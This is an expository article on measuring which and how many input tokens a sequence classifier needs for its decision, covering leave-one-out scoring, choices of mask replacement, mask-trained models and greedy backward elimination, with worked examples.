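# Measuring how many input tokens a sequence classifier needs, and whether the important positions are the same from one input to the next

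## The two questions and the terms they need

A sequence classifier is a trained model that takes a row of symbols and outputs one label from a fixed list. The row may be a film review to label "positive" or "negative", a stretch of DNA to label by whether a certain protein binds there, or a picture that another model has turned into a row of codes. Hospitals use such models to sort clinical notes, and AI companies use them to screen messages for attacks. Most are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and people can't tell from the weights which parts of an input produced a given label. One way to find out is to hide parts of the input and check whether the label changes. If it stays the same when most of the row is hidden, the model did not need the hidden part.

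The first question is how many input tokens must be kept for the classifier's decision to stay the same. The second is whether those tokens are in the same positions from one input to the next.

### From tokens to a label

A *token* is one unit of the input sequence, such as a word, a piece of a word, a DNA letter or an image code. Its *position* is its place in the sequence, counted from the start. If the comma counts as a token, the review "a superb film, truly wonderful" has six tokens, with "a" at position 1, "superb" at 2, "film" at 3, the comma at 4, "truly" at 5 and "wonderful" at 6.

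The classifier replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers learned in training) and adds information about the token's position. In a transformer, the design behind most current text classifiers, a stack of layers then mixes these vectors, so that the vector at "film" also depends on "superb" and "wonderful". To output one label, the model needs one vector for the whole input. Some designs average the vectors at all positions. Others, including the widely used BERT family, put an extra summary token at the front of every input and compute the label from its vector alone. Because that vector combines information from the whole input, *FlowCut* (2025), a method for trimming the inputs of image-and-text models, treats a token's closeness to the summary token as one sign of its relevance.

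A final layer turns the single vector into one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit for label k, the probability of that label is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. Logits of 2.0 for "positive" and −1.9 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so the model outputs "positive", the more probable label.

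*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines a typical case, a BERT-style classifier that labels clinical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. It takes up to 512 tokens, which are word pieces, and labels a study "rigorous" if the probability is at least 0.5. The 200 test studies total 80,901 tokens, or about 400 each. Computers process inputs in batches of equal length, so shorter texts get *padding*, which is meaningless filler tokens. An input made only of padding got a probability of 11.7 percent for "rigorous", so the classifier's default label, the one it outputs when there is no text, is "not rigorous".

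Padding and cutting both affect comparisons of positions across texts. Position 300 holds a word in a long text and filler in a short one. A text that is too long can be cut at either end. In 2025, *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success* described classifiers of clinical notes that took the last 512 tokens instead of the first, so position 1 of the model's input could lie deep inside the note.

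### The questions stated exactly

Here x is an input of n tokens, y is the label the model outputs on the full input, and f(y|x) is the probability it assigns to y given x. A set S of positions is a *sufficient set* if the model still outputs y when all the other positions are masked. Masking a position means giving the model a *replacement* for its token, which can be a special symbol, a zero vector, another token, or nothing at all. The choice of replacement can change the results considerably.

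Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier gives the example review a probability of 0.98 for "positive". It gives 0.94 with only "superb" left in place, 0.95 with only "wonderful", and 0.35 with every token masked. The sets {2} and {6} are then both sufficient and the empty set is not, so there are two smallest sufficient sets, each with one token. Even a single input may therefore have more than one "position that matters", which complicates any comparison between inputs.

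An *irreducible set* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any single token is removed. A *smallest sufficient set* has the fewest tokens possible for that input. An irreducible set may not be a smallest one. Suppose the review continues "and never dull", and "never dull" is enough for a positive label but neither word is enough alone. That pair is irreducible, but it is twice the size of {2}. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between "subset-minimal" and "cardinally minimal" explanations. Finding an irreducible set is usually much easier than finding a smallest one. Six tokens have only 64 subsets, but 512 tokens have about 10^154. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that finding the smallest sufficient set for a common kind of neural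 network is NP-complete even with a fixed replacement. No known method avoids an explosive search in the worst case.

Some researchers require more than an unchanged label. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) require the probability to stay at or above a chosen threshold, which is 0.7 in their experiments on handwritten digits. At a threshold of 0.96, neither adjective in the example would be enough alone, so a count of needed tokens means little without the criterion. The count also depends on the label the classifier gives to padding alone. The classifier of Zhou and colleagues labels padding "not rigorous", so for a study with that same label, the smallest sufficient set is empty if padding replaces the removed tokens.

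The question about positions is whether the important ones are the same from one input to the next. A *per-input mask* is a set of positions to mask chosen separately for each input, while a *dataset mask* is a single set applied to every input. *Mask transfer* means applying the mask found on one input to another. If the important positions are the same for every input, transfer should preserve the classifier's decision about as often as each input's own mask does. That would be surprising for free text, but less so for image codes. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) ranked positions in a row of codes by their importance for classifying images, and got much the same ranking by repeatedly masking the least important position.

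#### Agreement and accuracy

*Agreement* is the share of inputs on which the masked input gets the same label as the full input. *Accuracy* is the share on which the model gives the true label. If the person who wrote "a superb film, truly wonderful" was being sarcastic and gave the film one star, the classifier's label of "positive" is wrong. "Superb" alone still yields "positive", so this input counts towards agreement and against accuracy.

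Agreement is the measure to use because the question is what the model needs, and accuracy under masking also depends on how accurate the model was without masking. Even when agreement is high, accuracy can rise or fall. The classifier of Zhou and colleagues was right on 87.9 percent of its validation texts. If a mask gave 95 percent agreement on those texts, accuracy could be as low as 82.9 percent, if every changed label had been right. It could be as high as 92.9 percent if every changed label had been wrong, because with two labels, changing a wrong one corrects it.

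#### Position, content and role

"Superb" in the example has a position (2), a content (the word itself) and a role (praising the film). Small rewrites can change some of these and keep others. In "truly wonderful, a superb film", the word keeps its content and role but moves to position 5. In "a dreadful film, truly awful", position 2 still holds an adjective that expresses the verdict, but its content is the opposite. In "a superb waste of film", the word keeps its position and content but no longer praises anything.

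The last case is common. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, a 2025 study of messages to a crisis line, notes that a word token's effect on a transformer's output depends on context. So if a mask fails to transfer between two inputs, they may still depend on the same word at different positions, or on different words that play the same role. Comparing positions alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

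### What the measurement is for

One use of these measurements is to find shortcuts, which are surface features that are associated with a label in the training data but have little to do with the task. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. As Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK*, this association does not show that a model trained on the data relies on the word. They edited suspect features out of the text and checked how the prediction changed. Of ten features that had passed their statistical tests, the older language model BERT depended on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. Masking is cruder than a careful rewrite, but it also tests whether a model relies on part of the input by removing that part and checking the prediction.

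Safety classifiers are an obvious place to apply these measurements. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested filters meant to catch prompt injection, meaning instructions smuggled into a model's input. One filter, ProtectAIv2, flagged 53.9 percent of a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, but only 23.8 percent once those words were removed. The Deepset filter's rate fell only from 87.6 to 86.7 percent, so something other than the trigger words was causing its false alarms. Newer filters also differ in how they respond to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guard's false alarms rose from 1.77 to 10.62 percent as harmless prompts went from one trigger word to three, while the new LLaDA-Guard raised none. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) read this kind of dependence from the weights of a simple linear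 detector, but could not do the same for its transformer detectors. Masking works on both because it needs only the outputs.

Medicine raises a similar worry. Zhou and colleagues found that two standard attribution methods highlighted words like "randomized" and "blind", which is reassuring because the classifier assesses trial methods. *Beyond Classification* (2026) reviews the risk that image classifiers instead rely on scanner artifacts or the borders of the picture. Knowing which tokens a decision needs is also useful in engineering, since the others could be dropped and shorter inputs take less compute.

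### Scoring one token at a time

The obvious way to find the needed tokens is to mask each one alone and see how much the model's confidence falls. This is the *leave-one-out score*:

g(i) = f(y|x) − f(y|x without i)

This definition follows *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). As before, y is the label the model outputs on the full input. A positive score means that removing token i lowers the model's confidence in y. Scoring n tokens takes n runs of the model, plus one on the full input.

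Feng and colleagues credit the method to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which erasure methods for text classifiers usually trace back to. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single dimensions of word vectors, units inside the network and whole words. They scored each erasure by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *true* label, so the score could also be used to study errors. A negative score marks a word whose removal helps the model get the answer right. For their strongest network, the effect of "best" depended on the sentence. Its average score over the test sentences was clearly positive, but it scored −0.80 in a negative review that began "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film".

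The leave-one-out score is still in use. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to the recorded steps of AI agents, comparing the likelihood of an action with and without an earlier step.

For the example review, the illustrative classifier might give these values:

| Masked token | Probability of "positive" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | – |
| "a" | 0.98 | 0.00 |
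| "superb" | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "film" | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| comma | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| "truly" | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| "wonderful" | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "superb" and "wonderful" | 0.40 | (not a single token) |

Every single-token score is close to zero, and the six scores add up to 0.04. Masking either "superb" or "wonderful" changes almost nothing because the other is enough for the decision, but masking both causes a drop of 0.58. Masking all six tokens because their scores are low would therefore lose the decision. Keeping only the top-scoring token, "truly", would also lose it if that token is not enough alone. No cutoff on the scores recovers the right answer, which is one token, either "superb" or "wonderful".

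The same problem arises with other numbers. Carter and colleagues consider a model whose output is the maximum of several functions, each computed from its own separate group of tokens. Let the strongest group give g₁ and the runner-up g₂. Masking a token in the strongest group can lower the output by at most g₁ − g₂, because the output cannot fall below g₂. Masking a token outside that group does not lower it. If the groups are about equally strong, all leave-one-out scores are near zero, even if the decision depends heavily on having at least one group intact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the extreme case, with AI agents in place of tokens. Three agents supply the same perfect answer, which is worth 14 points whether one or all three are present, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 14 − 14 = 0.

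Real inputs repeat information often enough for this to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on long visual documents in which the fact needed for an answer appeared more than once. For 41 to 56 percent of the items, a region looked unnecessary when masked alone, but masking every copy of the fact changed the answer. Random masks of equal area changed only 3.7 to 10.1 percent of answers, so the effect did not come merely from covering part of the page.

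Scoring each token by what it achieves on its own makes the opposite error. "Superb" and "wonderful" would both score high, so a set built from the top scores would keep both. *Training Noise Token Pruning* (2024), a method for shortening the inputs of image classifiers, describes this as wasted capacity and removes near-duplicates in a separate step.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also went beyond single words and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination was infeasible, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to pick the words, with a larger reward for changing the label with fewer removals. This method handles redundancy, but it doesn't measure the size of the smallest sufficient set. In the example, the smallest label-changing set is both adjectives, two tokens, while the smallest sufficient set is one token. If the reviewer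 had added three more synonyms, each enough alone, the smallest label-changing set would grow to five tokens and the smallest sufficient set would stay at one.

Counting how many tokens are enough requires scores that account for the tokens already masked. Once "superb" is masked, the score of "wonderful" rises from 0.01 to 0.57, because no remaining token can make up for its removal. Greedy elimination therefore masks the token whose removal hurts the prediction least, rescores the rest, and repeats.

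## Choosing what stands in for a masked token

Greedy elimination computes every score on a masked input, so the choice of replacement can affect which token it removes first and how many tokens the model appears to need. Researchers use at least six replacements, which differ in what fills the masked position and in what happens to the tokens around it.

### What each replacement does inside the model

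Models of the BERT family have a *MASK symbol*, with a learned vector like any other token. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns to fill in hidden words from their context, usually with 12 or 15 percent of the tokens hidden. Replacing a token with the symbol leaves all the other tokens in their positions. But fine-tuning, the stage that turns the pretrained model into a classifier, uses labelled examples that contain no MASK symbols, so masked sentences are no longer typical inputs for the fine-tuned model, as Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. Elimination also masks a far larger share of the tokens than the 15 percent hidden in pretraining.

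Masking with a *zero vector* sets every value in the token's vector to zero. If the model adds its position information afterwards, the later layers still receive the token's position but nothing about the token itself. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026), a study of a DNA classifier, uses a graded version that multiplies the token's vector by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks the vector but keeps its direction. An *average embedding* replaces the token's vector with the mean of many token vectors. Neither is the vector of any real word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that both can add artificial information, much as black or grey dots do in a picture.

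*Deletion* removes the token and closes the gap. Deleting "a" from the example review moves "superb" from position 2 to position 1 and shifts all the later tokens too. This shift alone may change the output. It also complicates any study of positions, because after a few deletions a token's position in the model's input no longer matches its position in the text.

*Blocking attention* avoids the shift. In each transformer layer, the model updates the vector at position i with a weighted sum over all positions, using attention weights a_ij that add up to 1. Let m_j be 0 for a masked position and 1 for a kept one. Blocking replaces the weights with

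a′_ij = m_j a_ij / Σ_k m_k a_ik

If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the middle one changes the weights to 0.71, 0 and 0.29. The kept tokens stay in their positions, and software normally hides padding from a classifier in the same way. The blocked token can still leak into the prediction, because its position still computes a vector from it. A classifier that uses only the summary token ignores that vector, but one that averages all positions includes it unless the average also skips that position.

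The last option is to *sample substitutes*. A language model fills the gaps in several ways, the classifier runs on each completed text, and one averages the outputs, weighted by how probable each completion is. The inputs then look like ordinary text. But according to Balkır and colleagues, BERT restores the hidden word about half the time, so predictable words get low importance whether or not the classifier relies on them. In an elimination, a restored word is still in the input, so the count of needed tokens comes out too low.

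Their own remedy, for hate speech classifiers, was to train the substitute generator only on inoffensive texts, which keeps it from putting the hateful content back. But the test then measures how the classifier responds to an inoffensive passage in that place, rather than to the passage's absence. Each substitute can also be one to seven tokens long, so later tokens can again shift position.

### A comparison on the same masks

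Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made the most direct comparison of replacements in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, testing all of these except the average embedding. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, where the model labels how two sentences are logically related, and SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. They trained each combination with ten random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights of the new layers and the order of the examples. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell.

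Tokens were removed at random at the same rates for every replacement, so differences in accuracy reflect how the model handles the replacement rather than how much text is missing. The MASK symbol and blocking attention gave the highest accuracy. The table shows the largest margin between the better of these two and the third-best replacement.

| Model and dataset | Largest lead, in points of accuracy |
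|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

Some choices did much worse. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points below the MASK symbol. Sampled substitutes were regularly more than 10 points below the best method, but some of that gap may come from an uneven comparison. For the other replacements, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per input and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Sampling was more than ten times slower, so they used only one mask per input.

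High accuracy under masking is also an imperfect sign of a good replacement, because a replacement that leaked some of the hidden information would score well too. Blocking attention or using the MASK symbol is still sound practice for a classifier of this kind that has had no special training. Both methods also leave token positions unchanged.

### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the result

Even the best replacement produces *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. A common complaint is that one cannot tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the missing information or from the unusual input. Hase and colleagues trace this complaint to Sara Hooker and her co-authors.

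Hase and colleagues think this complaint is too weak. They argue that for one particular trained model, the cause is clear, because replacing the tokens changed the output. Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in training, the data do not determine the output, which then depends heavily on the random seed and the designer's choices of architecture and training settings. An explanation based on such outputs conveys something other than what people take from it, which Hase and colleagues call being "socially misaligned".

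They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone MASK symbol. The training data has no label for that input, but every importance score depends on the model's output for it.

This can change the token counts even when two models label every word in the dictionary identically. Suppose that with one seed the lone MASK symbol gets a probability of 0.9 for "positive", and with another seed 0.2. With the first seed, every word labelled positive has an empty smallest sufficient set, because the model still predicts "positive" when the word is masked, while every word labelled negative needs one token. With the second seed, the reverse is true.

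Real inputs usually keep some of their tokens, so the effect should be milder than in this example. One can measure how much milder by training the same classifier with several seeds and repeating the elimination on each. If the token counts vary widely across seeds while the accuracy does not, the counts are weak evidence of what the model learned from the data.

### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on masked inputs as well as full ones. For each example in a training batch, they add a masked copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. A classifier trained this way is a *mask-trained model*.

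Hase and colleagues argue that a copy of a review can keep the label "positive" even after losing all its praise, because over many such copies the model learns to give probabilities that fit the evidence still present. If half the texts that leave the same uninformative remainder are positive, the best output for that remainder is about 0.5.

Mask training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 85.84 to 85.08 percent. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on a dataset of questions about medical evidence, and there was no loss on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. On masked inputs, however, mask training improved BERT's SNLI accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. With 80 percent of the tokens removed, blocking attention beat the zero vector by only 2.23 points.

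Greedy elimination passes through every level of masking, from a few tokens to all of them, but this recipe includes no copies at either extreme. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, covered the full range by leaving half of each batch unmasked and drawing a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent for each example in the other half. They found no loss of ordinary performance for RoBERTa on 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic reading tasks.

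Random masks also differ from the masks a procedure picks. Training on the picked masks would match more closely, but Hase and colleagues estimate that it could require up to a thousand times as many model runs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar instead used a statistical test on the model's internal vectors after training to check whether inputs masked in order of importance still resembled the masked inputs used in training. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently.

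#### Small sufficient sets become harder to find

Mask training changes how many tokens a model needs. Hase and colleagues measured a *sufficiency loss*, which is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence when only a chosen set of tokens remains, in percentage points. They averaged it over sets that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens. A low loss means that the model is nearly as confident with a few tokens as with the full input. The figures below come from their simplest search method, which tries random sets and keeps the best one.

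| Dataset | Standard model | Mask-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 |

On SNLI, the standard model was on average slightly more confident with the chosen tokens alone than with the full sentences, while the mask-trained model's confidence fell by 15 points. A poor search does not explain such a rise in confidence, because the SST-2 sentences in this test were short enough to try every possible set of tokens, and this exhaustive search gave almost the same figures, −0.91 and 2.68.

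The loss did not rise on every dataset, and on BoolQ it fell. SNLI and SST-2 have the shortest inputs in the table, so keeping 5 percent of the tokens leaves only one or two. In FEVER it leaves about 14, and Hase and colleagues also left the claim to be checked unmasked. The choice between a standard and a mask-trained model therefore matters most when a method masks all but a few tokens.

Hase and colleagues attribute the low losses of standard models to the strangeness of the masked inputs. A search through many odd fragments easily finds one that pushes the model's confidence close to 1. If they are right, standard classifiers appear to need few tokens partly because masking produces such unusual inputs. The section on whether surviving tokens mean anything describes these fragments.

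### Whether a mask-trained model is the right model to measure

An obvious objection is that training a second spam filter on masked inputs and measuring it does not show how many tokens the first one needs. Hase and colleagues concede that including masked inputs in the training data would have produced a different model.

The difference may matter even if the two models are equally accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models with indistinguishable accuracy can lead to contradictory conclusions about which inputs matter. Training with masks also teaches a model to be less confident when little text remains, so its confidence should fall on small sets. The 15-point loss on SNLI may therefore reflect this training rather than the removal of an artifact, and the figures are not enough to tell which. The figures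 also measure confidence rather than label changes. A label can stay the same when confidence drops considerably, so a count based on unchanged labels might differ less between the two models.

The objection does not apply to a builder who has not yet released a classifier, because the builder can mask-train it, measure it and release that same model. This is the case Madsen, Reddy and Chandar have in mind. An auditor of a classifier already in use cannot do this, and may not have its weights or training data.

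A count from the standard model is still valid, but only for the replacement used. If two tokens and 23 MASK symbols get the same label as the full text, those two tokens are sufficient under that replacement. This does not show that the classifier largely ignores the other 23 words when they are present. As a precaution, an auditor can repeat the elimination with both attention blocking and the MASK symbol, and on a mask-trained copy if one can be made. If the counts stay about the same, they probably depend little on the replacement.

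### What the model outputs when everything is masked

Every study of this kind needs to record the label and probabilities the classifier gives when the whole input is masked. This takes very little compute, because fully masked inputs of the same length are identical (except, for sentence pairs, in the position of the separator), so one run per length, or per length and separator position for pairs, is enough. The check has to be repeated for each replacement.

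Inputs that get this default label on their full text need no tokens, as with the clinical study classifier described earlier. Averaging over all inputs would mix these zeros with the counts for the other label, so it is better to report the two groups separately.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use the check to test the model. A classifier that receives no words should do at least as well as always predicting the most frequent label. Their mask-trained models reached that level, but their ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa models fell below it, which means that they often predicted one of the rarer labels on empty inputs.

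The DNA study by Berman and colleagues shows how the architecture can cause a failure. Their classifier takes stretches of 1,500 DNA letters, cut into 250 tokens of six letters, and names the organism's superkingdom, phylum and genus. It uses *mean pooling*, which averages the vectors at all positions. Berman and colleagues expected roughly equal probabilities for all labels when they masked the entire sequence with zeros, but neither this nor a blank sequence produced them.

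A zero vector at the input becomes nonzero because the layers add learned constants. Each masked position therefore produces an output vector that carries no information about the DNA but still enters the average. If 240 of the 250 tokens are masked, 96 percent of the averaged vectors come from masked positions. Berman and colleagues fixed the problem by applying the mask again to the output vectors, just before averaging. The average is then zero when every token is masked, and only the constants of the final layer affect the label. They report that classifiers using the summary token do not need this step.

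Anyone who copies the fix must also choose a divisor for the average. Dividing the sum of ten kept vectors by 250 shrinks the average and moves the output towards the default, while dividing by ten does not, so the choice could change the number of tokens counted as necessary.

Equal probabilities may not be the right target. About half of the sequences in this dataset come from eukaryotes (plants, animals, fungi and their relatives) and only 4 percent from viruses. A classifier that had learned these proportions would give "eukaryote" a probability of about 50 percent on an empty input, rather than 25. Either output seems defensible, but a confident prediction of "virus" would not be.

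### Classifiers built on decoder-only models

Most of this evidence concerns BERT and its relatives. Many newer classifiers use *decoder-only* models such as Llama, which process text from left to right and learn by predicting the next token. These models generally have no MASK symbol, and papers use different alternatives. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with the padding token, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead of deleting tokens, because deletion would shift positions and might require tokenizing the text again.

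In these models, blocking has to apply from the first layer and while the model processes the input. Otherwise, later tokens pick up information from the blocked token before the block takes effect. If the classifier computes its label from the vector at the last token, blocking cannot hide that token.

Researchers disagree about whether a placeholder is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* picks a mask token for each language model, so that "He is a green hand" loses "green" but keeps its structure. The paper describes this as free of out-of-distribution effects. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues are stricter, and consider a replacement valid only if the model was trained on inputs that contain it.

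Measurements favour the stricter view. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study how masking tilts a model towards certain labels. In one of their examples, a classifier of brain scans switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the picture are blacked out, although the tumor is still visible. They measure the tilt by comparing how often each label occurs with and without masking. If p_k is the share of full inputs that get label k, and q_k the share of masked inputs, the bias is

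B = Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

which is zero when the shares are equal. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS", and compared this with several alternatives.

| Treatment of masked words | Bias on MedQA | Bias on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| placeholder string | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| blocked attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
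| fine-tuning on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| corrected outputs | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Among the plain replacements, blocking attention again did best, though only by a modest margin on MedMCQA. Fine-tuning on masked text helped surprisingly little, whereas the same treatment brought the bias below 0.001 for brain scans. The good results of mask training with BERT and with images may therefore not carry over to decoder-only models.

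The last row is the paper's own method, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b, where W and b are fitted so that the adjusted output on a masked input matches the label on the full one. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the weights. Its drawback for counting tokens is that a correction fitted to recover the original label will tend to raise agreement, so the count describes the classifier together with its correction.

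When little evidence remains, a good classifier leans towards the more common label, so the best bias score is not always zero. Suppose 60 percent of full inputs get label A and 40 percent get label B. With everything masked, an ideal classifier would choose A every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51.

Sampled substitutes have support here too. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that rewritten texts stayed in distribution for decoder-only models and that different generators led to consistent results, while other replacements did not. The problem of restored words still remains. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mention an option that takes less compute, which is to tell an instruction-following model in its prompt that the text may contain redacted passages and how they are marked.

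The most thorough solution is to build masking into pretraining. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to restore hidden tokens at every masking rate from none to all, so a missing token is an ordinary input for it. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A classifier fine-tuned from such a model would still need the all-masked check, because fine-tuning on complete texts made the MASK symbol unfamiliar to BERT.

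## Masking the least important token, step by step

Greedy elimination of input tokens goes back to the 2018 work of Carter and colleagues, who call it backward selection. Statisticians use backward selection to pick one set of variables for a whole dataset, but Carter and colleagues run it separately on each input, so each input gets its own mask. The method needs a replacement for masked tokens, a confidence threshold τ and the ability to query the classifier, but no access to its weights.

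### The algorithm

The function f(S) gives the probability of the original label when the tokens in S stay in place and all others are masked. The method applies to inputs for which this probability reaches the threshold when no tokens are masked.

1. Start with S containing all n tokens.
2. For each token i in S, run the model with i masked as well, and record the probability.
3. Mask the token whose loss leaves the highest probability. Take it out of S and put it on top of a stack.
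4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every token is masked.
5. Take tokens off the stack, the last one masked first, and restore them one by one until the probability reaches τ. The restored tokens are the sufficient set.

Step 5 needs no new model runs, because step 2 has already recorded the probability for every set that the rebuilding passes through.

For the review "a superb film, truly wonderful" and a threshold of 0.5, the elimination might mask "a", "film", the comma and "truly" in its first four steps. The classifier outputs 0.95 for "wonderful" alone and 0.94 for "superb" alone, so "superb" is masked next and "wonderful" last. Rebuilding starts with "wonderful", which is enough to pass the threshold. The result is a single token, which no cutoff on the leave-one-out scores could produce.

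Carter and colleagues then mask the set they have found and repeat the procedure on the remaining tokens until those tokens no longer reach the threshold. Here the second round returns "superb", and the method stops because "a film, truly" gives only 0.40. If an input with every token masked already reaches the threshold, the method returns no set, which matches the count of zero for inputs that get the default label.

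### Why the elimination has to run to the end

It is tempting to stop as soon as the probability drops below τ and to keep the last set that passed. But the probability can recover. Suppose a review consists of the three words "not bad, superb" (ignoring the comma), and the classifier gives these values:

| Words left in place | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not", "bad", "superb" | 0.95 |
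| "bad", "superb" | 0.45 |
| "not", "superb" | 0.42 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.40 |
| "superb" | 0.94 |

Masking any one of the three words leaves an input that fails the threshold of 0.5, so a method that stops at the first failure reports that the model needs all three. Full elimination continues past that failure, masking "not" and then "bad", and shows that "superb" alone meets the threshold.

Carter and colleagues found a case like this in a picture of a handwritten 9, using a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first failure would have returned a needlessly large set of pixels, which their network gave a probability of 0.700. The complete run found a smaller set with a probability of 0.704.

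The pattern was simpler for most of their beer reviews. The first words masked were usually evidence against the prediction. Masking most of the others then left the prediction unchanged, and the output fell quickly and steadily only when the last few critical words were masked. Stopping early would probably do little harm on such inputs, but it would save little computation. In a text of 512 tokens, the last 50 steps take 1,275 model runs, or about 1 percent of the total.

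### What the two propositions guarantee

The first proposition is that every set the method returns is irreducible, meaning that masking any one of its tokens brings the probability below τ. Suppose rebuilding stops after m tokens. With m − 1 tokens restored, the probability was still below τ. Those m − 1 tokens are the ones left when the elimination masked the least important token of the final set. Masking any other token of that set would have given a probability no higher, and so also below τ. The second part of the proposition is that the returned set is the smallest sufficient one among all the sets tried in that round.

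However, irreducibility means only that no single token can be removed from the returned set without making it insufficient. The set can still contain a smaller sufficient set. If "not bad" had scored 0.46 in the table above, the elimination would have masked "superb" first and never tried it alone. If neither "not" nor "bad" is enough alone, it would then have returned all three words. A second round would not have helped, because no words would have been left to search.

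The second proposition is that masking every set the method finds, across all rounds, lowers the probability below τ, unless the sets cover the whole input. The method therefore doesn't miss a second adjective that would be sufficient for the decision by itself.

The method guarantees more for a few simple kinds of classifier. If the confidence is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, the first set is a smallest sufficient set, because it consists of the features with the largest contributions. If the output is the maximum over separate groups of tokens, as in the case where all leave-one-out scores can be near zero, the rounds return exactly those groups, strongest first. A group of ten tokens could come out before a slightly weaker group of two, so the number of tokens needed is the size of the smallest set over all rounds. Carter and colleagues concede that trained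 networks do not generally satisfy the assumptions behind such guarantees.

### A case where greedy elimination goes wrong

An input has four tokens, a, b, c and d, and the threshold is 0.5. The full input scores 0.95. Masking only a lowers the score to 0.94, and masking only b, c or d lowers it to 0.80. If only two of b, c and d are left unmasked, the score is 0.40. If only one token is left unmasked, the score is 0.60 when that token is a and 0.20 when it is b, c or d. The fully masked input scores 0.10.

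| Step | Tokens in place | Probability after masking one more | Token masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 0.94 for a, 0.80 for b, c or d | a |
| 2 | b, c, d | 0.40 for each | b (a tie) |
| 3 | c, d | 0.20 for each | c |
| 4 | d | 0.10 | d |

Rebuilding restores d (0.20), then c (0.40), then b (0.94), and returns {b, c, d}. This set is irreducible, since removing any one of its tokens lowers the probability to 0.40, but it is three times as large as the sufficient set {a}. The mistake happens in step 1, which masks a because removing it lowers the probability least while the other three tokens are present. The elimination never restores a.

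The second round finds the short set that the first round missed. With b, c and d masked, only a is left, and it gives 0.60, so the method returns {a}. This works because the two sets have no token in common. If the short set had been {a, b}, and a alone were too weak, the second round could not have found it because b was already masked.

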